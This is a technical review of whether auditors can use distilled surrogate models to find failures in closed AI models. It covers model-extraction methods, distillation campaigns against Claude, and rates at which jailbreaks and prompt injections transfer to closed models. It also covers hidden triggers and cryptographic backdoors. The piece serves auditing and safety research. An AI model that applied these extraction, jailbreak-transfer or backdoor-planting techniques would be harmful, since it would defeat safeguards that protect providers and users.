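Broad copying made the models worse at answering factual questions, while narrow copying closed more than a third of the gap with ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two-thirds for the larger one. The broad copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy trained on the most data also did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT itself. Apparently, the crowd workers were impressed by confident, well-organised answers and didn't notice the errors in them.

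The copies also became less toxic, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. This is encouraging for auditors, who often want to study refusals, but the researchers compared average toxicity scores, and two models can have the same average while refusing different prompts. Failures that depend on the target's knowledge are harder to copy, because a copy without that knowledge will make different mistakes.

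Later evidence weakens the paper's pessimistic conclusion about capability. Gudibande and colleagues noted that they had tried only simple imitation, and they expected better results from stronger starting models and far more data, both of which have since become available. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, concentrating on coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training by trial and error. Anthropic says distillation lets competitors gain powerful capabilities in a fraction of the usual time and cost.

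None of this shows that these models are faithful copies of Claude. The laboratories wanted Claude's skills and had no reason to copy its mistakes, and Anthropic does not report how closely the resulting models match it.

The finding that narrow copying works better has held up with newer models. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) copied one skill, judging the quality of answers, from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models, with budgets of roughly 300 to 2,000 queries. The copies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters in the main experiments and 0.6 to 32 billion in others. The researchers asked the targets to score single answers, then derived comparisons and rankings from the scores. The derived comparisons agreed with the targets' direct comparisons about 89% of the time. At best, the copies were 87.0% accurate at choosing the better of two answers and 73.3% accurate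 at scoring. An auditor could use such a copy to look for biases in how a model grades, but not to find prompts that elicit dangerous instructions.

### Six methods with the same budget

Studies of copying are hard to compare because they use different models, prompts and budgets. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) held these fixed and compared six methods at 1,000 queries each. The target was Llama-3.3-70B, and every copy started from Llama-3.1-8B. The target's weights are public, but the researchers gave the copying methods only the text it generated.

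The researchers measured capability as average accuracy on six standard tests. To measure fidelity, they gave both models 3,000 new prompts and compared the replies with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. On their scale, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0.

| Method | How it trains the surrogate | Capability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
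| SODA | To prefer the target's replies to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | To reproduce the target's replies | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | To reproduce only the answers extracted from the replies | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | To reproduce replies to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.1% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | By comparing its own attempts with the target's replies | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| GAD | To fool a second model that tells the two apart | 55.8% | 0.148 |

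The methods rank differently on capability and fidelity. Model Leeching practically ties for first on capability but comes last on fidelity, because it discards everything in a reply except the answer. QEDKS is fourth on capability and first on fidelity. An auditor who chose a method by test accuracy could end up with a capable model that doesn't respond like the target. The fidelity score covers only ordinary replies, not failures.

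Raising the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 did not improve fidelity. QEDKS scored 0.350 at both budgets, while SeqKD fell from 0.343 to 0.139 and its replies became highly repetitive. The team used the same training settings at every budget, so better settings might have prevented SeqKD's decline. QEDKS's score may have been flat because the two Llama models already resembled each other before any copying began. The main comparison includes no score for the surrogate before training, so it can't show how much of the fidelity came from copying.

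Another experiment in the same paper does include that baseline. Here the target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the surrogates started from Qwen2.5-7B. Liu, Zhao and colleagues counted how often each model chose the same answer as the target on 508 multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Same answer as the target |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before copying | 27.8% |
| SeqKD copy | 25.2% |
| SODA copy | 25.4% |
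| QEDKS copy | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, unrelated | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the target's smaller sibling | 70.5% |

Two of the three methods did not help by this measure. The third helped considerably, but its copy still agreed with the target much less often than the sibling did, and using the sibling required no queries. The sibling probably did better partly because it is better at answering exam questions, and agreement on those questions doesn't establish that two models share the same failures. Still, an auditor with 1,000 queries may gain more from choosing a closely related open model than from training a distant one. A closed model such as Claude, however, may have no close relative with public weights.

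### Defences against distillation

The agreement test in that experiment was meant to let owners identify copies of their models, on the assumption that a copy will agree with its target unusually often. In this case it would have wrongly identified the sibling model as a copy. The test was one of ten defences in the benchmark, all tested at 1,000 queries, and none worked reliably against every copying method.

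Three of the defences look for suspicious queries. Two of them flagged every batch of questions generated by QEDKS, with no false alarms. But when the queries came from a pool of mostly ordinary user prompts, none of the three flagged more than 5% of the batches. The false-alarm rates are very rough, because the researchers tested only four batches of harmless traffic. Red-team prompts are more uniform and unusual than ordinary conversation, so these detectors would probably notice an auditor more easily than they would a patient competitor.

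Three other defences alter the target's replies to make them less useful for training. ADS reduced the fidelity of the QEDKS copy from 0.142 to −0.074 and its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, while DOGe raised the copy's fidelity to 0.180. The SeqKD and SODA copies had fidelity scores close to zero even without a defence, so their results provide little evidence about whether these defences reduce fidelity.

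The remaining three hide a statistical signal in the replies that a copy should pick up in training, but the signals mostly did not appear in the copies. One test, Radioactivity, also gave a false positive, with overwhelming evidence of a signal in a QEDKS copy trained on replies that contained none.

A real provider can use evidence beyond the text of the queries. Anthropic traced the three campaigns through IP addresses, shared payment methods and other account data, with some help from other companies. It also says it is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for customers. If these work, they could also make an honest auditor's surrogate less faithful to the original model.

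### What APIs withhold

Developers also make copying harder by returning less information. Several of the methods above depend on log-probabilities or similar scores. When Tramèr and colleagues had only the predicted label, copying took up to 100 times as many queries. Carlini and colleagues needed 0.25 queries per raw score with log-probabilities and 3.7 without them, roughly 15 times as many. Even the slower method relied on an API setting that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens.

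Without log-probabilities, a red teamer can easily miss uncommon behaviour. Suppose a target begins its reply to some prompt with "Yes" 10% of the time. If the API reveals the log-probability of that token, the auditor can learn this from one query. From text alone, the auditor would need about 900 replies to estimate the figure to within two percentage points. Most auditors would send the prompt only once, and nine times out of ten they would not see the behaviour. A surrogate trained on one reply per prompt has the same problem, because the less likely replies are usually missing from its training data. Conventional distillation avoids this by training the student on the teacher's full probabilities.

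The other major omission is reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. A customer with ordinary API access doesn't get the unedited text, so a surrogate may learn to reach the same answer for different reasons. The traces are evidently valuable, because two of the three laboratories tried to get them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. An explanation written on request may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer, so a surrogate trained on such explanations could mislead an auditor about the causes of a failure. Anthropic now tries to detect requests of this kind.

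### The auditor's budget

MiniMax's campaign accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot's for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek's for just over 150,000. An auditor with a budget of 10,000 queries would have about one-fifteenth of DeepSeek's number and 1/1,600 of the total. Money only partly explains this gap. At an assumed price of two cents per exchange, 10,000 exchanges would cost $200, DeepSeek's 150,000 would cost $3,000, and all 16 million would cost $320,000. A well-funded audit could afford the $3,000.

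Access is a tighter constraint. The laboratories spread their traffic over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges each. An auditor who openly sent 10,000 from one account would be sending 15 times that average. The signs of distillation that Anthropic lists, such as large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few capabilities, also fit systematic red teaming, so the auditor risks losing the account as well as the money.

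An auditor who wants an up-to-date surrogate would also have to collect new replies after each release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A budget of 10,000 queries is better suited to narrow copies. If each skill took 2,000 queries, the larger budget that Sun and colleagues used, 10,000 queries would be enough to copy five separate skills but would leave none to confirm any failures on the target.

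## Whether failures found in a surrogate occur in the target

Most tests of premise 2 use jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model do something that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers look for prompts that work on an open model, send them unchanged to a closed one, and count how many still work. If they send only the prompts that worked on the open model, the share that works on the closed model is the surrogate's failure precision. Figures published in 2026 for closed models range from 0% to 90% and depend heavily on the surrogate and search method.

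### Recent closed models

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the surrogate. An automated search found 40 conversations that led it to give detailed harmful instructions, and a judge model scored each response 5 out of 5 for harm. A score of 4 means a nearly complete set of instructions. The researchers then sent the same conversations to five closed models.

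| Target | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 40 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | 25 |

Precision on GPT-5 is 70% if a score of 4 is enough, but 17.5% if the failure has to be as severe as it was in the surrogate. With only 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 82% for the 70% figure and 9% to 32% for Opus 4.7. The judge was also gpt-oss-120B. If it overrates the harm in some kinds of reply, that error affected both the selection of the 40 conversations and the scores of the targets. Still, seven serious failures of Opus 4.7 from 40 queries is a good result for a red teamer.

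The same study shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. Conversations that worked on the small model Qwen3-8B worked on gpt-oss-120B only 2% of the time, while 70% of those found on gpt-oss-120B worked on Qwen3-8B. Factors other than size also mattered, since conversations found on Llama 3.1 70B worked on the smaller gpt-oss-20B just 8% of the time.

People who search by hand have found a similar asymmetry. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The researchers then re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on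 Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44–81% of the time. These rates may be too high, because participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for another.

An attack that works on a robust model tends to work on weaker ones too, while the reverse is much less common. Auditors would therefore do best with a robust surrogate, but the most robust models in the competition were closed. The most robust open-weight model is the next best choice, which may partly explain why gpt-oss-120B worked so well as a surrogate.

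Attacks did not always work again, even on the model they had originally broken. The reported share that did was 50% or more for several models, including the Claude and GPT families. A precision of 40% can therefore be close to the highest an auditor could measure with one attempt per prompt. A single attempt also can't rule out a failure. If a prompt works half the time, one attempt has a 50% chance of missing the failure, and there is a 3% chance that all five of five attempts miss it.

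### How much the surrogate contributes

Some failures that appear to transfer would have happened without any attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter surrogate Qwen2-VL-7B to design an image that makes models comply with harmful requests. GPT-5 failed on 26% of the test requests with this image and 24% with no attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 20% with the image and 30% without it. The image hardly helped with GPT-5 and apparently made Claude more careful, so the failure rates with the image would be misleading on their own as evidence of transfer. The researchers attribute the poor result to the large gap in size between the surrogate and the targets.

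Wu, Wang and colleagues (*JailBound*, 2026) made a fuller comparison. They started with one prompt for each of 169 combinations of harm, setting and type of attack. They optimised these prompts using two variants of a search that relied on the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, then tested the results on other models. For open targets, they also tested the original prompts and prompts optimised directly on each target. The table shows how often the prompts succeeded, with results for optimised prompts averaged over the two variants.

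| Target | No search | Search on the surrogate | Search on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7% | 43.9% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 44.4% | 42.5% |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 36.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 29.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 20.8% | – |

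On the six open models, searching on the surrogate raised the success rate by 20 to 28 percentage points. It was at least three-quarters as effective as searching on the target itself, and slightly more effective on Mistral-7B. This is strong evidence for premise 2, but only for targets smaller than the surrogate. For the closed models, the study does not report a success rate for the unimproved prompts. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have failed on 15% of the unimproved prompts, the search added only about 6 points.

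Choosing a surrogate from the target's own family brought no obvious advantage. Qwen2.5-7B is a smaller model from the same family as the surrogate, yet the prompts worked no better on it than on Gemma or Mistral. Models that answer exam questions similarly evidently don't necessarily share weaknesses, even though that similarity made the model from the target's family look like a good surrogate in the earlier agreement test.

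The success rates in the table cover all the prompts, including those that failed on the surrogate, so they do not measure failure precision. The two variants of the search also show that the prompts that work best on the surrogate may not work best on other models. One variant favoured prompts that worked well and stably, and the other favoured prompts for which a small change could switch the model between refusing and complying. The stable prompts worked on the surrogate 71.6% of the time and the sensitive ones 48.4%, but the sensitive ones did better on every other model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (25.5% compared with 16.1%). The stable prompts may have fitted the surrogate too closely, although Wu and colleagues did not test for the cause.

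### A decade of mixed results

The earliest attacks through a surrogate usually worked on the target too. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), researchers trained a surrogate for an image classifier at the company MetaMind, using only the labels its API returned. They altered pictures of handwritten digits so that the surrogate misread them but a person would not. MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24% of the altered pictures. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports a rate of 88.94% for a classifier on Google's servers, using a surrogate trained with 800 queries.

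These classifiers were easy targets because the companies' services had trained them on a small public dataset of digits that the researchers uploaded. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) contrasts this with attacking Google's Cloud Vision service, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. Any wrong digit also counted as a success. When Wallace and colleagues needed a specific error from Google's translation system, reversing the meaning of a word, they succeeded 22% of the time.

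For chatbots, the best-known method is GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It uses gradients to find a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results: strings found on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, worked more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. In tests reported in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG succeeded 98.3% of the time on GPT-3.5, but only 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.

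*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) and *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) both reported negative results on transfer. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) cites both as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models with heavy safety training. The 2026 result for images on GPT-5 and Claude is consistent with this.

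Newer attacks have nevertheless transferred well to models on which GCG mostly fails. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven attack methods, all using Qwen3-8B as the surrogate. The researchers sent the prompts that worked on Qwen3-8B to two closed models. On OpenAI's o4-mini, 2% of GCG's prompts worked, compared with 18.7% for PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt based on the replies, and 64% for AGR, the researchers' own method. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 2.7%, 27.3% and 71.3%.

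A transfer rate therefore reflects the search method as much as the pair of models. GCG came last of the seven, although it makes the most direct use of gradients, which are a main reason for wanting a surrogate's weights. PAIR needs only a model's replies, so an auditor could run it on the target without a surrogate. AGR guides its search with attention, which an auditor can't see without the weights, so its result is a better argument for having a surrogate.

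### Predicting which failures transfer

Angell and colleagues tried to find out why some jailbreaks transfer and others don't. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model can be the source of an attack on each of the others, which gives 20 × 19 = 380 pairs. The test set combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs. Every model answered every input 10 times, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). If j₁, …, j₁₀ are a model's scores on one input, then:

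- jailbreak strength = (j₁ + … + j₁₀) / 10
- jailbreak success = the largest of j₁, …, j₁₀

Strength is high only if the input works reliably, while one bad reply out of ten is enough for a high success score.

To measure how alike two models are inside, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the most similar activations. If G_A is the set of all such links in model A and G_B the set in model B, then:

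Representation similarity = (links in both G_A and G_B) / (links in either)

A score of 1 means the two models group the prompts identically. The measure works for models of different sizes because it compares which prompts are neighbours, not the activations themselves. It uses only harmless prompts, so it doesn't directly measure whether the models refuse the same things.

For each pair, the researchers checked how well an input's strength on the source predicted whether it would succeed on the target, meaning score at least 0.5. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They averaged the two directions between each two models, so the 380 pairs give 190 distinct values.

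No pair with high similarity had weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so similarity appears to be sufficient but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is encouraging for applying this relationship to larger models.

A surrogate can have a high AUROC but low failure precision. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 inputs succeed on a target, and that all 10 are among the 1,000 strongest on the surrogate. The AUROC is then at least 0.90, yet only 1% of those 1,000 inputs succeed on the target. The ranking would still save the auditor most of the queries, as with surrogate B earlier.

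The finding also seems to conflict with that of Wu and colleagues, whose stronger prompts transferred less well. But Angell and colleagues ranked a fixed set of inputs, none tailored to a particular source model, while Wu and colleagues compared prompts that two searches had fitted to the surrogate. An attack's strength may predict transfer well among ready-made attacks but poorly after heavy optimisation against a single model.

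### Distillation on harmless replies

If similar models share weaknesses, then making a surrogate more similar to the target should make its failures transfer better. Angell and colleagues tested this by distilling three models into students from other families:

| Target (teacher) | Surrogate (student) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B |
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B |

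The researchers trained each student on its teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and sent the teacher no harmful requests at this stage. They added to the training data 5,120 refusals that the student had generated before training, because fine-tuning can otherwise weaken a model's safety training.

Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. For the Gemma and Qwen pair, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours on average to sharing about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, because scores above 0.5 had been rare among the original 20 models.

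Transfer improved too, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new attacks that the researchers optimised using the students' weights. To measure transfer, they took the inputs whose strength on the student was above a threshold and averaged those inputs' success on the teacher. This average rose for all three pairs at every threshold, from 0.5 to 0.9. The larger students gained the most from the new attacks.

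This shows that distillation can make a surrogate's failures more relevant to the target even when the training data contains none of the target's failures. It is less certain whether greater similarity is the cause. Angell and colleagues compared each student with itself before training, which doesn't separate the effect of copying this particular teacher from the effect of training on 52,000 more replies. Transfer also kept increasing after similarity had levelled off. They suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

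Distilling Llama-3 8B into a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family barely changed how similar the two models were. Models in the same family often share training data, or the smaller one is already distilled from a larger one, so there was little left to gain. An auditor can probably skip this kind of distillation if an open model from the target's family exists, and it is most promising when none does.

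### Applying the results to a closed target

All the targets in the study by Angell and colleagues were open models, and those in the distillation experiments had at most 27 billion parameters. The students were about 40% to 90% as large as their teachers. An auditor of a frontier model may face a much larger gap in size, and the failure of the image attacks on GPT-5 suggests that this gap could matter. The 52,000 replies are more than five times the 10,000-query budget considered earlier, although similarity rose so early in training that fewer might be enough.

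An API-only auditor can't measure representation similarity to a closed target either, since this requires the target's activations. But the auditor can test a sample of the surrogate's failures on the target to estimate precision, the share that also occur there. If 10 out of 50 do, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. Comparing five candidate surrogates this way would take 250 queries, or a few times more with repeated attempts. Similarity would mainly help an auditor choose which surrogate to build before using queries to build it.

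An auditor is in a better position when the product is based on a known open-weight model. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from the original model's activations whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned version. The classifiers were right about 75% of the time or more on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B that were not used to train them. To use this method, an auditor needs the original model's weights but not the product's.

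These figures also depend on the judge that decides whether a reply is a failure. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, even if it is harmless, and so greatly overestimate transfer. The effect is largest when real transfer is rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 surrogate failures really occur in the target, and that a judge flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 20% of the other 90 replies. It will count 28 failures, almost three times the true number.

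A second judge helps only if the two judges agree more often than they would by chance. *AdversaBench* (2026) found that judges can agree on most verdicts while their chance-corrected agreement is close to zero. This happens when nearly all the cases are failures, because judges that label most cases as failures will often agree by chance. An auditor who confirms only the surrogate's most promising failures could easily end up with such a one-sided sample, so the sample sent to the judges should also include replies known to be safe.

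### What a mathematical guarantee would require

*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for classifiers, a failure of a surrogate will eventually transfer to the target. The method starts with an image that the target classifies correctly. It trains a student on the target's outputs, uses the student's gradients to find a slightly altered image that the student gets wrong, and sends this image to the target. If the target doesn't make the same mistake, the method adds the image and the target's output to the training data and trains a new student. ARIsTEO, the program for testing satellites and other physical systems, uses false alarms in much the same way.

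The proof relies on the fact that all the altered images lie within a small distance of the original. An endless sequence of points in such a limited region must contain points that come arbitrarily close together. Let z₁ and z₂ be two such images, with z₁ an earlier false alarm and z₂ the new student's failure. The student has trained on z₁, so the difference between its output and the target's is less than ε/4 there, where ε is a small number fixed in advance. If that difference can change by at most β per unit of distance, and the two images are less than ε/(4β) apart, then:

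difference at z₂ < ε/4 + β × ε/(4β) = ε/2

If the student scores its wrong answer above every other answer by a wide enough margin (more than 2ε in the paper), the target must give the same wrong answer.

In experiments on small colour pictures in ten categories, the method needed an average of 32.8 queries to find a failure, counting only successful attacks, compared with 368 for a leading method that searches the target directly. The best student was a very small network, while a larger one needed more than 4,000 queries. A small student was enough because it only had to resemble the target on inputs close to one picture.

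The theorem does not carry over to chatbots, and Lukyanov and colleagues leave language models to future work. It assumes that:

- Inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Prompts consist of separate tokens, and replacing one token can reverse the meaning.
- The target returns its full probabilities. The proof doesn't cover a target that returns only its chosen category, let alone one that returns only text.
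- Each new student matches the target almost perfectly on every input sent so far. None of the distilled chatbots described above came close to this.
- The student always has a failure within the permitted distance, and its outputs don't diverge from the target's too abruptly between one input and the next.

The theorem also sets no limit on the number of rounds. A similar guarantee for chatbots needs no calculus, but it is useless in practice. If the student never repeats a false alarm and always has another failure to offer, the auditor must eventually reach a real failure, because the number of prompts of a given length is finite. That number is so large, however, that auditors of chatbots have to rely on measured transfer rates instead.

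### Failures other than jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are a hard test for a surrogate because developers work to prevent them in their own ways and may place filters around a closed model that the surrogate lacks. Ordinary mistakes may transfer more easily. *AdversaBench* reports that prompts which caused errors in reasoning, following instructions or using tools in a model with 8 billion parameters also worked on a much stronger one with 70 billion. The researchers conclude that the prompts exposed general patterns of behaviour, not weaknesses of one model.

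*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, as do models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. If this pattern holds as open models improve, they should become better surrogates for finding factual errors. However, the study mainly measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas an auditor needs to know how often the target also fails on questions the surrogate fails on.

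Distillation can also introduce failures that the target doesn't have. For example, the copy of the medical model gave unsafe answers more often than the original did.

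## Rare, hidden and disguised behaviour

Premise 3 concerns the opposite error, where the target has a failure that the surrogate lacks. A short proof shows that an auditor can't always avoid it.

Imagine two targets, T₁ and T₂, that give the same reply to every query the auditor sends. They differ elsewhere, because T₂ gives dangerous instructions whenever a prompt contains a certain code word. The auditor starts with public knowledge K, such as open-weight models and published jailbreaks, and some random numbers R. The first query, q₁, depends only on K and R, so it is the same for both targets, and so is the reply. The second query depends on K, R and that reply, so it is the same too, and so on up to the last query, q_N. Training the surrogate is a calculation F on these ingredients:

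S = F(K, R, q₁, T(q₁), …, q_N, T(q_N))

Everything used to build the surrogate is the same for T₁ and T₂, so the surrogate is the same too. If it fails on the code word, it raises a false alarm about T₁, and if it doesn't, it misses the failure of T₂. The auditor can run ten million prompts through the surrogate and study all its weights without learning which target it came from. The argument also covers targets that reply at random, as long as both give each reply with the same probability to the prompts the auditor sends them.

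Copying therefore adds computation and prior knowledge, but no new facts about the target. A surrogate can still help the auditor choose what to ask next. If it leads the auditor to the code word, one more query to the target can distinguish T₁ from T₂. But the surrogate will lead the auditor there only by luck unless K or the earlier replies contain a clue to the code word.

### How many queries a rare trigger takes

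Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, worked out how much an auditor can learn about a model that is safe except on certain inputs, called triggers. On all other inputs it behaves exactly like a safe model. The results use these symbols:

- m is the number of queries.
- ε is the probability that a random test input is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use is a trigger.
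- L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- η is the risk of missing the trigger that the auditor will accept.

For a self-driving car, for example, δ can be much larger than ε because the test data may contain hardly any snow, while a customer in a snowy region drives through it on nearly every trip.

If the auditor draws test inputs at random, the chance that none of them is a trigger is (1 − ε)^m, or roughly e^(−mε). To bring this down to η, the auditor needs

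m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

Suppose a trigger appears once in 100,000 test prompts. For a 95% chance of seeing it, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the auditor needs about 300,000 queries. With 50,000 queries the chance is 39%, and with 10,000 it is under 10%. Even if the auditor sees the trigger, the surrogate may not learn it, since a single example among 50,000 can easily have no lasting effect on training.

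Srivastava also proved a lower limit on the error of any estimate of the model's risk in real use. However the auditor turns the replies into an estimate, the expected error for either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

If δ is 0.1 and L is 1, the trigger adds 0.1 to the model's risk. In the example above, the expected error is still at least 0.015 after 50,000 queries. Training a surrogate is one way to make an estimate from the replies, so the limit applies to it too.

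Auditors can also choose each query in the light of earlier replies. To cover this case, Srivastava considered triggers that a random rule scatters over all possible inputs without any pattern. Every new query then has the same probability ε of being a trigger, however cleverly the auditor chooses it, and m queries have at most an mε chance of finding one. The lower limit on the error becomes

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

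In the example this is only about one in a million. Triggers without a pattern are, on average, as rare in real use as in tests, so they do little harm unless somebody knows what they are.

Another theorem covers an auditor who has a probe, a tool that detects from the model's activations whether a trigger is present. The number of samples this auditor needs no longer depends on ε. If the probe is right 90% of the time both on triggers and on other inputs, about 15,400 samples each of test and real-use data are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But the theorem also assumes that the auditor has a sample of inputs from real use. An API-only auditor with the same sample could send it to the target and average the harm, and about 185 inputs would be enough by the same inequality that Srivastava used. Data on how people use the model would therefore be more useful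 for this purpose than access to its internals.

All these limits are worst cases. Srivastava built models to be as hard to test as possible and notes that the results don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The limits also apply to an auditor who tests the target directly, so they give no reason to prefer direct testing to a surrogate.

### Backdoors with a secret key

Cryptography can produce harmful triggers that are practically impossible to find by testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism for changing its decisions. It then sells applicants instructions for altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so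 that the model always approves the loan.

The researchers proved that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier. Their method uses digital signatures, which a program can check without the secret key needed to produce them. The altered model checks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of the input and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even someone who has seen several doctored inputs can't produce a new one without the key. A surrogate trained on the altered model's replies would therefore be the same as one trained on the original's.

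Having the weights doesn't always let an auditor find hidden behaviour. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with the full model and its training data. A dishonest trainer plants the backdoor by following the normal training procedure and tampering only with its random numbers. The researchers did not show this for networks like those behind chatbots.

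Srivastava's version splits each input into two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves when f(π) = x for a secret function f. Anyone who holds a second secret, the trapdoor, can find a matching π for any x, so every input in real use can be a trigger (δ = 1). If each part is 128 bits long, a random pair has less than a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of being a trigger. The result fails if the auditor can compute f, because the auditor can then pick any π and compute the matching x.

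These proofs rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and they apply only to triggers that someone builds on purpose. They are a strong argument against certifying a model from an untrusted supplier by queries alone, but they have little bearing on failures that arise by accident.

### Providers who prepare for the audit

A dishonest provider can also pass an audit honestly and change the model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies this for a simple property, the gap between the rates at which a model accepts people from two groups. An auditor can estimate this gap to within t using a number of random queries proportional to 1/t². But the provider may then switch to another model that gives the same answers to those queries and different answers to others. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within t of the true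 gap for every model the provider could switch to in this way.

This can take far more queries. In one of their examples, the first group has a single member, whom the model always rejects, and the second has n members, of whom it may accept any combination. However large n is, 24 random queries are enough for an ordinary estimate of the gap between the groups' acceptance rates to within 0.25, with 90% confidence. Suppose n is a million, and the model rejects all 400,000 members the auditor queries. A replacement model that gave the same answers could reject or accept all of the other 600,000, so the gap could be 0 or 0.6, and no single estimate is within 0.25 of both. A manipulation-proof audit needs at least 500,000 queries.

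Knowing what kind of model the company uses can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. If the auditor knows that the model is a linear formula with d inputs and that each group's data follow a normal distribution, that number need only grow roughly in proportion to d for an ordinary estimate, almost regardless of t.

Yan and Zhang's practical method for choosing queries involves training surrogates of the company's model, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They proved that this effort is wasted if the company's model can produce any pattern of answers. After the audit, the gap could still lie anywhere within a range of width

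2 − (share of the first group queried + share of the second group queried)

Before any queries, the gap between the groups can be anything from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. Querying 10% of each group reduces the width to 1.8, whichever people the auditor picks, so no strategy beats random sampling. The same is true for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the company uses and has to allow for every pattern.

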